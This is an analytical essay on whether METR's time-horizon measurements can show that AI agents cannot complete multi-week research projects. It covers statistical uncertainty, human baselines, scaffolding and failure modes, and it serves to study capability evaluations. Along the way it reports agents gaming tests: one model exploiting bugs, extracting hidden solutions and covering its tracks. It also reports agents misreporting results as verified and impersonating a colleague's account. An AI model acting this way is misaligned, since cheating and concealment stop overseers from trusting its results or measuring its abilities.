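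The 16-hour figure is for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added to its chart in May 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* gives it as a lower bound. The 80% figure is also uncertain, and Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts it at about 4 hours. The table shows how much such differences change the predictions. Its last column assumes that the true 50% horizon is twice the lower bound.

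| Task length | Horizons of 16 h (50%) and 3.1 h (80%) | 16 h and 4 h | 32 h and 3.1 h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 91% | 94% | 89% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 40 hours | 32% | 29% | 47% |
| 80 hours | 20% | 17% | 37% |
| 120 hours | 15% | 12% | 31% |
| 167 hours | 12% | 9% | 27% |

For a three-week project of 120 hours, the predicted success rate ranges from about one in eight to nearly one in three. The longest tasks in the suite take people about 30 hours, so the rows for 40 hours and longer are extrapolations, and they cover the whole range of junior-researcher work (40 to 167 hours). Even if the curve is right, these rates are too high to say flatly that the model can't do such projects.

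METR uses a bootstrap to estimate an interval around a horizon. It draws task families at random from the original set, allowing repeats, then draws tasks within those families and runs within those tasks. It refits the curve to the resampled data and records the horizon. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded horizons form the interval. Drawing whole families matters because models tend to succeed or fail together on similar tasks, so 228 tasks in 79 families provide less information than 228 unrelated tasks.

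The interval shows how much the horizon might have differed if METR had used entirely different tasks of the same kind, so it is too wide for comparing two models that attempted the same tasks. It is too narrow for other purposes, because resampling can't account for an error that all the tasks share.

### Whether repeated attempts help

An agent with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length could succeed in half its attempts at each task, or always complete half of the tasks and never the others. METR found a mix of the two for GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, around the horizon it then gave the model. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

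Nguyen and Fithian found the same tendency across 26 models. If each run succeeded independently with the probability the curve predicts, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all successes or all failures. In METR's data, 83% were.

Whether success varies mainly between attempts or between projects matters more to the inability argument than a few hours' difference in the horizon. Suppose a 20% success rate on 80-hour projects means that each attempt has a one-in-five chance. Ten attempts would then produce at least one success 89% of the time, and a developer who could recognise the successful result could use it. If the 20% instead means that the agent can do one project in five and has no chance at the others, ten attempts would help very little. In METR's data, shorter tasks appear closer to the second case. Evidence for a claim about long projects should therefore include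 how success varied between projects and between attempts at the same project, as well as the average.

### From TH1 to TH2

METR's first suite, TH1, had 170 tasks, 14 of which would take a person 8 hours or more. In January 2026 METR replaced it with TH1.1, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and revising 53, usually because a description was confusing, a scoring program had errors or an agent could cheat too easily. The new suite has 228 tasks, and 31 of them take 8 hours or more.

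Only 5 of those 31 tasks have measured human times, one fewer than in TH1, and the other 26 have estimated ones. So METR doubled the number of long tasks without timing more people on them.

Changing the tasks also changed the estimated horizons of the same models. GPT-5's rose 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, while that of one 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The new values mostly lie within the old intervals. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which also shortened the estimated doubling time. Comparisons between two models should therefore use horizons from the same suite.

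When METR introduced the new tasks, it also switched to different software for running the agents, and it repeated the TH1 tasks to measure the effect of the switch. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes, and o3's fell from 94 to 78. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with the old software, probably because its prompts and tools suited them better. Overall, the new tasks account for more of the change than the new software does.

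On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, the penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The penalty can have this much effect because the strongest models fail so few tasks that the data alone do not determine the curve's slope well.

Later that month, in a research note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) found that capping task length at 8 hours would reduce 50% horizons by 10 to 15%. It also thought 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% higher, though it could not rule out anything from no change to a 50% increase. These adjustments do not change a horizon's order of magnitude, but they matter to a developer that sets a limit of, say, 20 hours and wants to claim that a model with a measured horizon of 18 hours stays below it.

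TH2 followed on November 20, 2026, when METR published its new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes the addition of both tasks with much longer estimated lengths and open-ended work, some of which requires judgement.

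An argument about multi-week projects needs long tasks, which are the hardest to time. Timing one attempt at an 80-hour task takes two weeks of a skilled person's work, and four attempts take eight weeks and may not produce one success. Kinniment and colleagues cover difficulty estimation and baselining in an appendix. Anyone who cites a TH2 horizon in an inability argument should report from that appendix how many tasks of the relevant length people completed and how METR assigned lengths to the others.

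### Too few tasks that the model fails

METR can estimate a horizon accurately only if the suite has plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than it. For a strong model, there are very few longer tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 take 16 hours or more, so one broken scorer moves the observed success rate in that range by 20 percentage points. METR therefore labels measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

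The usual sign of this problem is an interval that extends much further above the estimate than below it. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR said of such results, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The lower end is reasonably firm because the model solved many tasks of a few hours, but METR had too few tasks that the model could not do to estimate the upper end precisely.

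A claim that a model is capable has to rest on the lower end of the interval, and a claim that it is incapable has to rest on the upper end. A developer can't use these data to show that Opus 4.6 stays below a limit of 40 hours, even though the central estimate is less than a third of that limit.

Adding long tasks helps narrow the interval around the estimated time horizon. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate on TH1 and 2.3 times on TH1.1. However, the lengths of most of the new long tasks were estimated, and the interval doesn't account for errors in those estimates.

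The slope also becomes uncertain when there are few failures. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's first results for that model, a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. By the formula above, the slope is 0.41, much flatter than the 0.59 of the worked example. Extrapolated to an 80-hour project, this curve predicts 16% success, almost as much as for a model with a 16-hour horizon. With a slope of 0.59, it would predict 9%.

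It seems unlikely that Opus 4.5 was unusually good at very long projects. METR has tried giving all models one shared slope, and Nguyen and Fithian found that, on 11 of 12 measures, this predicted results on unseen tasks better than separate slopes did. A prediction for multi-week projects should probably use the shared slope, or at least show the results with both shared and separate slopes.

### Errors in the human times

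The curve is also fitted as if every task length were exact, even though some are based on only two or three people or on an expert's guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes METR's data to estimate how this uncertainty affects the horizons. If the errors are random and differ from task to task, they mostly cancel out, and the intervals around the horizons widen by only 14%.

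Errors that make all the task lengths too long, or all too short, are more serious. If METR's baseline workers as a group were faster or slower than typical experts by as much as individual workers differ from each other, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 16-hour horizon could then be 7 hours or 37. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, because multiplying all lengths by the same number doesn't affect the rate of growth.

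ErnestScribbler also counted the failed human attempts that METR leaves out. Suppose two people finish a task in 5 hours and two others give up after 8. METR records 5 hours, though a typical worker would need longer. Including the failures increases the estimated task lengths and raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47%. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the recorded lengths of those tasks are too short compared with the easy ones, and even the doubling time could be wrong.

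Baseline workers also have only the task's instructions, while a company's own researcher knows the code, the earlier attempts and which colleague to ask. METR therefore thinks its task lengths probably overstate how long an expert would need in ordinary work. Naam cites estimates that a generally skilled programmer takes up to ten times as long as an expert in the particular field. If the full factor applied, a 16-hour horizon would correspond to about an hour and a half of an insider's work.

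Anyone who makes a claim about project length therefore has to specify whose hours they mean. METR's hours suit a claim about new hires, but a developer that asks its senior staff how long the projects behind its last model took gets insider hours. A project that took them 120 hours could take a newcomer up to 1,200, and on the curve in the worked example, the predicted success rate falls from 15% at 120 hours to 2 or 3% at 1,200. The inability argument looks much stronger after this conversion, but the factor of ten is the top of a rough range, so a careful developer would not rely on it. Timing a few recent hires on real projects is a better solution.

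### Runs in which the agent cheated

An agent that exploits a flaw in the test can score a success without doing the task. On RE-Bench, for example, one agent skipped the training it was supposed to speed up. METR searches for such runs using language models, keywords and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide how to score them.

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model METR tested in June 2026, cheated too often for METR to consider any estimate of its time horizon reliable. The Decoder reports that the model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to cover its tracks, and that it cheated at the highest rate of any publicly tested model. Estimates of its 50% horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating.

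The range is so wide because no treatment of the cheated runs is satisfactory:

- Counting them as failures gives the lowest horizon. This is unfair to an agent that could have done the task honestly and took the shortcut because it was quicker.
- Counting them as successes gives the highest horizon and credits the agent with work it never did.
- Leaving them out biases the remaining sample, since an agent may cheat most on the tasks it finds hardest.

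An inability argument depends on what the model could do if it tried, and a cheated run doesn't show that. Developers making this argument will still be tempted to count cheating as failure, because doing so gives the lowest horizon and seems strict. Closing the loophole and running the task again would settle the matter. If that isn't possible, the developer should report the horizon under every treatment of cheating and make an argument that holds even for the highest one. For GPT-5.6 Sol, no argument that required the horizon to be below a limit in the 40-to-167-hour range would have held.

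METR concluded from its wider assessment, not the curve alone, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not much more capable than other leading models and would not make fully automated AI research possible. This conclusion may well be right, but it is an expert judgement rather than a measured time horizon.

### Whether every doubling is equally hard

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of task length makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption on the 228 tasks of TH1.1. They replaced log₂(t) in the formula with f(log₂(t)), where f in effect converts human time into difficulty for an AI. The function f is a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces. It can be steep in some places and flat in others, but it can never fall, and it is the same for all models.

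A flexible curve can fit the data better simply because it is flexible, so they repeatedly fitted it to four fifths of the task families and predicted the results on the rest. Both versions of the curve they tested predicted better than the straight-line version on all 12 measures. The improvement came mainly from AI models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

The spline is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Tasks that take a person 3 minutes are about as hard for an AI as tasks that take 30, so a small improvement is enough to move a model's horizon from one to the other. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is the same tenfold step on METR's chart, but it takes a much larger improvement. Some of the rapid growth in horizons around the time of GPT-4 therefore reflected a smaller gain in ability than it seemed to.

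For the strongest models, the spline and the straight line give nearly the same curve, so the reanalysis hardly changes the horizons that matter for current inability arguments. But Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect difficulty to keep rising in a straight line beyond the longest existing tasks, which weakens the case for extrapolating the horizons. If difficulty were flat again between 30 and 160 hours, perhaps because a four-week project needs much the same skills as a four-day one, a model that could do the shorter project would soon manage the longer one. A modest improvement would then push its horizon past the entire junior-researcher range. If difficulty instead rose steeply, the horizon might stay below that range for years. Developers can find out which is true only by testing models on tasks of that length.

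The time a task takes humans predicts AI success well across METR's tasks as a whole. It predicts success much less well in some other fields, and METR found only a weak relation on tasks that involve understanding videos. Anyone quoting a horizon for a new kind of work should first plot difficulty against human time and check that harder tasks generally take humans longer.

### Two critics of the chart

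In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the measurements are almost no help in predicting whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. His main complaints are that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR's human completion times come from a very small, biased sample of people close to its own staff.

METR's original paper lists systematic differences between its tasks and real work. A program scores every task, no other people or agents are involved, few tasks require using a scarce resource efficiently, and few have a penalty for mistakes. METR also says in its FAQ that its tasks are much cleaner than real work and that agents do worse on messier tasks.

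Witkin's point is a good reason not to infer from a long time horizon that a model can do a job. It is a much weaker objection to inferring from a short horizon that a model can't. If clean tasks are easier for agents than messy ones of the same length, a model that fails clean 40-hour tasks will probably also fail messy 40-hour projects. This inference would be a mistake only if the developer had chosen tasks that are unusually hard for agents.

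The complaint about the sample is harder to dismiss. METR describes its baseline workers as skilled professionals, mostly from leading universities, which supports their competence but doesn't make the sample larger or more representative. ErnestScribbler's figures suggest that a consistent bias could move every horizon by a factor of about two. That error is large for a claim that depends on a precise limit, but it would not overturn a claim with a tenfold margin.

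Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, responded to the excitement over Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. He objected that 50% success is a low bar, that there are no data for 95% or 99%, and that the chart covers only software. He also disagreed that Mythos had "broken" the chart, because the existing tasks leave plenty of room for improvement at an 80% success threshold.

METR agrees about software and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. On reliability, it answers that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken ones would ruin the result. If 2% of the tasks have a faulty scorer that rejects correct answers, no model can reach 99%. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow much as the 50% and 80% horizons have.

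The time horizon depends heavily on the chosen success rate. On the worked example's curve, the 95% horizon is about half an hour and the 99% horizon is about 4 minutes. Someone who wants to hand over work without checking it should use figures like these, and Marcus is right that a 50% horizon is of little use to them.

Arguing that a model can't do a project requires looking at the low-success end of the curve, since rare successes can be enough for a company that runs many copies. The same curve puts the 5% horizon at about 520 hours, or 13 weeks of full-time work. That number is much too far from the data to believe, but it illustrates why a 50% horizon shorter than a project doesn't establish that the model can't do it. The room for improvement that Marcus points to at 80% doesn't show inability either, because ruling out occasional success on long projects requires data from tasks on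 which the model almost always fails.

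## Why success falls as tasks get longer

METR's curve shows how success falls with task length, but not why. The causes matter to an inability argument because a developer can remove some of them in a week by changing the scaffolding, while others will last until somebody trains a better model. Scaffolding, also called a harness, is the software that runs the model in a loop, gives it tools, and controls which text it sees and when the work ends.

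### A constant failure rate

The simplest explanation is that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work that a task contains. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, compared this idea with METR's early data and found that it fitted about as well as the logistic curve. Success then falls with task length the way a radioactive substance decays:

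success rate = 2^(−task length / 50% horizon)

In Ord's model, an agent's 50% horizon is its half-life, and each doubling of a task's length squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of getting each day's work right has a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task, because it has to get both days right.

The agent in the earlier worked example has a 50% horizon of 16 hours. Its 80% horizon is 16 × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 5.2 hours, and its 99% horizon is 16 × ln 0.99 / ln 0.5, or about 14 minutes. An 80-hour project lasts five half-lives, so the agent completes it 1 time in 32, or about 3% of the time.

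The measured 80% horizon is only about 3.1 hours. A constant failure rate predicts 87% success at that length, but the agent manages 80%, so it fails more often on short tasks than a constant rate would imply. For the 80-hour project, the logistic curve gives a 20% chance of success. The gap between the two models there is less closely tied to measurement than the gap at 3.1 hours, because METR has no 80-hour tasks and both predictions are extrapolations.

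An AI agent's failure rate may fall as a task goes on, because an agent that misreads its instructions fails at the start and one that gets past the start is fairly safe. Ord moved to this view in February 2026. His *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* describes a reanalysis of METR's data that added a second number, k, to the half-life formula. The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls during the task if k is below 1. The fitted values were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people, so a person with the same 50% horizon as an agent would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

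The other possibility, which Ord had raised in a footnote in 2025, is that tasks differ. Suppose the agent has a constant failure rate on every task, but half the tasks are of a kind on which its half-life is 64 hours and half are of a kind on which it is 6 hours. Averaging the two gives nearly the measured curve:

| | One constant rate | Logistic curve | Two kinds of task, each with a constant rate |
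|---|---|---|---|
| 99% horizon | 14 minutes | 4 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 5.2 hours | 3.1 hours | 3.9 hours |
| Success at 40 hours | 18% | 32% | 33% |
| Success at 80 hours | 3% | 20% | 21% |
| Success at 120 hours | 0.6% | 15% | 14% |

The agent in the last column does not improve as it works. It succeeds on 21% of 80-hour tasks because it succeeds on 42% of the easier kind and almost none of the harder kind.

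Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that this ambiguity is general. Whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is here, some mixture of constant rates reproduces the logistic curve exactly. More data of this kind wouldn't help, because the curve gives only the success rate at each task length, not how the risk changes within a task.

Repeated runs of the same task give more information about whether the failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant, the chance that two runs of a 10-hour task both succeed equals the chance that one run of a 20-hour task succeeds. If the rate falls as the task goes on, two 10-hour successes are less likely than one 20-hour success, and if it rises, they are more likely. Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs and found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. The results pointed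 to a rising rate for all five of the strongest models in the TH1 data.

The evidence for a rising rate is fragile. In the TH1.1 data, the rise disappeared for all ten of the strongest models when Zhao kept only the tasks on which METR had timed people. The apparent rise could also occur because long tasks are harder for agents than their human times suggest, not because of how a run unfolds. The test assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, which nobody has checked. Testers could settle the question by running agents on shorter and longer versions of the same task.

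A developer making an inability argument shouldn't quote the 3%. That figure depends on a single constant rate, which is inconsistent with the measured 80% horizon, and it is the lowest of the available predictions. The developer would do better to find out whether its research projects resemble the tasks on which agents still perform well or the ones on which their performance drops sharply.

### Errors that lead to more errors

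A constant rate also assumes that an agent's mistakes don't make further mistakes more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a simple task that required no planning or knowledge. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a number to each word. On each turn, it receives a word and must look up the number and add it to a running total.

Qwen3-32B, an open model, got the first step right almost every time, but within 15 turns fewer than half of its runs were still free of errors. Its accuracy on each new step also fell as the runs went on, so a small, constant error rate per step doesn't fully explain the failures.

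To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns that the model could see. When the record contained only correct answers, accuracy at turn 100 was still somewhat below its starting level, which they attribute to the length of the text. Accuracy fell further as they planted more wrong answers in the record, an effect they call self-conditioning. Language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, so a record full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely.

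Larger models lost much less accuracy as tasks got longer. Those with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 if the record of earlier turns had no errors, but planted errors still made them less accurate. Models that write out their reasoning before answering didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. For models that don't, deleting old turns helped, but telling them to check their own work didn't fully solve the problem.

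This cause therefore looks removable, and developers have probably removed most of it, since leading models now think before they answer. GPT-5 could already carry out more than 2,100 of these steps in one reply with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4. But adding numbers is very different from research, and Sinha and colleagues describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for real work.

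Their arithmetic also shows that a small gain in reliability can greatly increase the length of task an agent can complete. If every step has to be right and each succeeds with probability p, the agent's chance of success falls to 50% at ln 0.5 / ln p steps. That is 69 steps when p = 99% and 693 when p = 99.9%, though a test of single steps would show an improvement of only 0.9 percentage points. Failure on a long task is therefore weak evidence of any deep inability, and a small gain in reliability could overturn an argument based on such a failure.

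### Losing track of the project

A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. A research project soon produces more code, logs and failed attempts than the window can hold. The scaffolding then has to drop or summarise something, and the agent may repeat a failed experiment because the record of it is no longer in the window. A bigger window only partly helps. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites studies in which models got worse as their input grew, even when the extra text was blank space.

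Two research teams built scaffolding to deal with this. Both tested their scaffolding on MLE-Bench Lite, a subset of 22 easier competitions from MLE-Bench, and one also tested on the full set of 75 past machine-learning competitions. The agent gets 24 hours for each competition and earns a medal if its entry would have won one.

*Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents ML-Master 2.0, which sorts what the agent has learned into three stores. The first holds the raw code and error messages from the current round of experiments. The second holds short notes on what worked and why, which a model writes at the end of each round to replace the raw text. The third holds advice from other competitions. In one competition, this kept the model's context to about 70,000 tokens at most, while the full record would have exceeded 200,000.

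ML-Master 2.0 won medals in 56% of the 75 competitions, up from 29% for its predecessor. The team had also switched to a newer model, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the scaffolding. A smaller test on MLE-Bench Lite kept the model fixed. The full system won medals in 73% of the 22 competitions, and removing the condensed notes lowered this to 59%. That is a difference of only three medals, based on a single run of each version, so the true effect of the notes may be much larger or smaller.

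*Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. It compares three kinds of scaffolding, each run three times with the same model, GLM-5. AIDE, an older system, won medals in 35% of the Lite competitions, ML-Master 2.0 in 65%, and the paper's own system, AiScientist, in 82%.

AiScientist divides the work among specialist agents that read the task, set priorities, write code and run experiments. Each specialist writes its plans, results and diagnoses to files in a shared workspace, and the next specialist reads the relevant ones. A coordinating agent sees only short summaries and a list of the workspace's contents.

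Without the shared files, the medal rate fell from 82% to 50%. The agents still submitted valid entries and won nearly as many bronze medals, but fewer silver and gold. They evidently needed little memory to get something working but a lot to keep improving it. In one competition, AiScientist ran 74 cycles of experiments over 23 hours and improved its best result 18 times.

The gains are smaller where the work is closer to research. On PaperBench, the test of reproducing published papers, AiScientist raised GLM-5's score from 23% to 34% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 21% to 31%. Researchers given 48 hours reached 41% in the original study, but a different AI model graded their work, so the remaining gap is approximate.

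Adding memory doesn't always help. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten open models on long tasks, comparing a plain agent loop with one that added a memory scratchpad. The scratchpad made six models worse and left the other four about the same. So AiScientist's result supports a particular way of organising a project's records more than it supports memory in general. MLE-Bench and PaperBench also limit how long the agent may run, and neither team timed people on the competitions, so nobody can convert these gains into hours of task length.

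### Wrong turns that agents don't reverse

People also make mistakes on long projects, and many of those projects succeed because people notice the mistakes. In METR's early data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. If their failure rate had been constant, they would have succeeded on 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at repairing earlier mistakes, though he also noted that a mix of stronger and weaker workers in the sample could produce the same pattern.

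*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that didn't notice its mistake. Its task was to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, over the company chat where some code was. Logged in as an administrator, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

For their main study, published in November 2026, Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. They had Claude read each run in full and identify the earliest error that led to the failure. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median delay before it showed in the result was another 67% of the run. If those proportions held for a three-week project, which nobody has tested, the fatal error would occur on the third day and show in the result about two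 weeks later.

An early median for the first fatal error doesn't show whether the failure rate falls over time. If errors occurred at a constant rate and the tasks were so hard that the agent succeeded only once in forty attempts, the median would also be about 18% of the way through the task.

In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the agent's mistake before the run failed. The agents acted on that evidence in only 7 of those runs. They never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but carried on in 19. One agent whose job was to verify the answer noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

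When agents did respond to a problem, they usually changed their next action but kept the false belief that had caused the problem, so it came back in another form. None of the 34 responses fully removed the error. Restoring a saved copy from just before the mistake would have been enough in 35 runs. In most of the others, the fault was in the plan or the instructions, so the agent would have repeated the mistake.

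These figures understate how well agents recover from errors, because the sample contains only failed runs. It leaves out every agent that made an error, caught it and finished the task. Even in some of the failed runs, the agent repaired a real mistake but failed because of a different one. Nobody has checked a sample of Claude's readings by hand. Most of the runs were also short, with a median of 9 steps in the larger group and 33 in the smaller, and the tasks involved answering questions and writing programs rather than doing research.

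Better tools might fix weak recovery, but this is less clear than it is for memory. Wang and colleagues judged that an independent reviewer, reading the evidence the agents had ignored, could have caught the error in 74% of the runs. They didn't rerun the tasks with such a reviewer. A reviewer also helps only if the agent acts on the review, and in one of the research runs described earlier, the agent declared its project finished shortly after its own reviewer had recommended rejection.

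Some failures had causes outside the agents. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter blocked a request and ended the run. In 25 of those runs, the test software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Counting these runs as model failures would underestimate the model, which is dangerous when the results are used to argue that it lacks an ability.

### Stopping or settling too early

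Scaffolding can largely prevent agents from quitting long before their budget runs out. *AutoLab* (2026) ran four models in scaffolding designed for small code fixes, and added instructions to be persistent because the models tended to submit too soon. *EdgeBench* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in 12-hour runs, with a basic setup that already stopped them from quitting. Scores often improved when it also gave the agent an explicit goal to keep active until it had validated the result, or restarted the agent in a loop with at most two hours per round. The gains varied by task and model.

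Settling is harder to prevent. An agent that settles keeps working but only polishes its first workable approach. In the MLE-Bench Lite runs, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 improved fastest in the first few hours and then largely levelled off. AiScientist started more slowly because it spent time reading and planning, but it kept improving after Codex stalled.

More rounds of work alone don't stop agents from settling. Chen, Chen and colleagues used PaperBench to compare a basic agent with one that works through many more rounds. With GLM-5, the extra rounds raised the cost from about $5 to $55 a paper, and the score fell slightly, to 22%. AiScientist, whose agents could build on what earlier rounds had found, reached 34% for $12. Settling may therefore be partly a memory problem, because an agent that can't see what it has already ruled out is less likely to try something different.

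### How much lies in the model and how much in the scaffolding

Nobody has properly measured how much each cause contributes to the decline. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, calls this one of the most consequential open measurement problems in the field. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) claims that on long tasks scaffolding matters more than the choice between models of similar strength. It also describes the experiment that could refute this claim, which would vary the model and the scaffolding separately to see which affects the results more.

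The AiScientist results contain a very small version of that experiment, with two models and two kinds of scaffolding. The plain scaffolding is AIDE for the competitions and the basic agent for PaperBench.

| Test | Model | Plain scaffolding | AiScientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-Bench Lite, medal rate | Gemini 3 Flash | 45% | 82% |
| MLE-Bench Lite, medal rate | GLM-5 | 35% | 82% |
| PaperBench, score | Gemini 3 Flash | 19% | 31% |
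| PaperBench, score | GLM-5 | 23% | 34% |

Changing the scaffolding moved the medal rate by 36 to 47 points, compared with at most 11 for changing the model. On PaperBench, the scaffolding changed the score by about 11 points and the model by about 3. These results support the claim, but the comparison favours scaffolding because the two models are of similar strength, while the scaffolding ranges from a simple loop to a system built for this kind of work.

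Across generations of models, however, most of the growth in time horizons has probably come from the models rather than the scaffolding. On TH1.1, METR's horizon for GPT-5 is about 60 times the one for a 2023 version of GPT-4. When METR changed its agent software, the horizons of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o3 changed by about a third or less. The old and new software were both general-purpose, so specialised scaffolding might have made a bigger difference, but a factor of 60 would be surprising. Scaffolding can still determine how much of a day-long task a particular model completes.

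Newer models also do worse as tasks get longer. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 on building 3D scenes in which one event has to trigger the next. Astra scored about a fifth as high on 13-step sequences as on short ones. When it ran inside the Codex scaffold, its score dropped less than that of any other system tested. Building 3D scenes isn't research, but the results suggest that even the strongest models of 2026 decline on longer tasks and that scaffolding still helps.

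Scaffolding helps least when a single step is too hard for the model. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) found smaller gains on tasks that depend mainly on one skill, such as mathematical reasoning or algorithm design, than on tasks where the difficulty is keeping a long series of actions on track. If a three-week project fails because the agent loses its notes, developers can fix that without changing the model. Better notes won't be enough if the agent can't tell a real 3% improvement from a faulty comparison, though a separate check on the data might catch that fault. The second kind of failure better supports the argument that the model is unable to do the work.

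A claim that a model can't do autonomous research also has to remain true after the model is tested. Training a new model takes months and a great deal of money, but anyone with access to an existing one can improve its scaffolding, possibly without the developer's knowledge. A horizon that METR measured with general-purpose software is therefore closer to a lower bound on what the model can do. Showing inability requires an upper bound, which means testing the model in the best research scaffolding available and leaving a margin for later improvements.

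## Testing research work that has no quick check of success

An agent that can't tell a real improvement from an apparent one caused by a faulty comparison may fail at an afternoon's work as easily as at a three-week project. Task length would then be a poor guide to what the agent can do. Such an agent lacks judgement, the ability to choose well when feedback is slow, costly or absent.

Claude Opus 5.5 beat the experts on Jaffe and Sherburn's 67-hour tasks, where each experiment gave a score that helped the solver choose the next one. A researcher might instead spend one hour reading five proposals for new training methods and picking one for the company's next large training run. It takes months to find out whether the choice was good, and nobody ever finds out what the other four methods would have done. By task length, the first job is 67 times as demanding, but an agent might well do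 it better than the second. OpenAI's own figures also vary widely by kind of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involve writing code for inference systems.

Most tests can't detect a lack of judgement, because a program has to be able to score the answers. In a passage Witkin quotes from its original time-horizon paper, METR acknowledges that automatic scoring restricts the form of a solution, which makes tasks less open-ended and reduces the need for value judgements. Naam calls the result a selection bias towards cut-and-dried tasks. Lee points out that in real workplaces it is sometimes unclear which task needs doing, and people may disagree afterwards about whether someone did it well.

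### What passing the tests leaves out

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark in which AI agents fix real problems in open-source software. A program runs tests on each proposed change and marks it pass or fail. In March, METR (2026) published a study of whether the projects' maintainers would accept the changes that pass. The Decoder reports that four experienced developers who maintain three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes for the study. These maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

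Maintainers sometimes reject good work, so METR also had them review human-written changes and used those reviews as a baseline. If, hypothetically, maintainers accepted 70 of every 100 human changes and 35 of every 100 agent changes, the agents' adjusted acceptance rate would be 35/70, or 50%. After METR made an adjustment of this kind, about half of the passing changes still fell short.

Maintainers' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below the automatic scores, according to daily.dev. Their reasons for rejecting changes included poor code quality, damage to unrelated code and failure to fix the original problem. Better tests could catch most of the damage and the failed fixes. Code quality is more a matter of judgement, because it depends on whether a change suits the project and whether the next person can work with it.

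A correction of this size would greatly reduce a time horizon. The agent in the earlier worked example passes 50% of 16-hour tasks and 80% of 3.1-hour tasks. If people could use only half of its passing work, it would produce usable results on 25% of the 16-hour tasks and 40% of the 3.1-hour ones. It would have no 50% horizon, since even passing every test would only bring it to 50%. Nobody has shown that the same proportion holds for METR's tasks or for research, so this example only illustrates how much a time horizon depends on the definition of success.

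The study is weaker evidence that agents cannot do this work. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and each had one attempt, while a human contributor would revise the change after reading the maintainer's comments. METR therefore does not describe the gap as a fundamental limit.

Newer models can still score high without producing acceptable work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from everyday work at Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

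### Unpublished research questions

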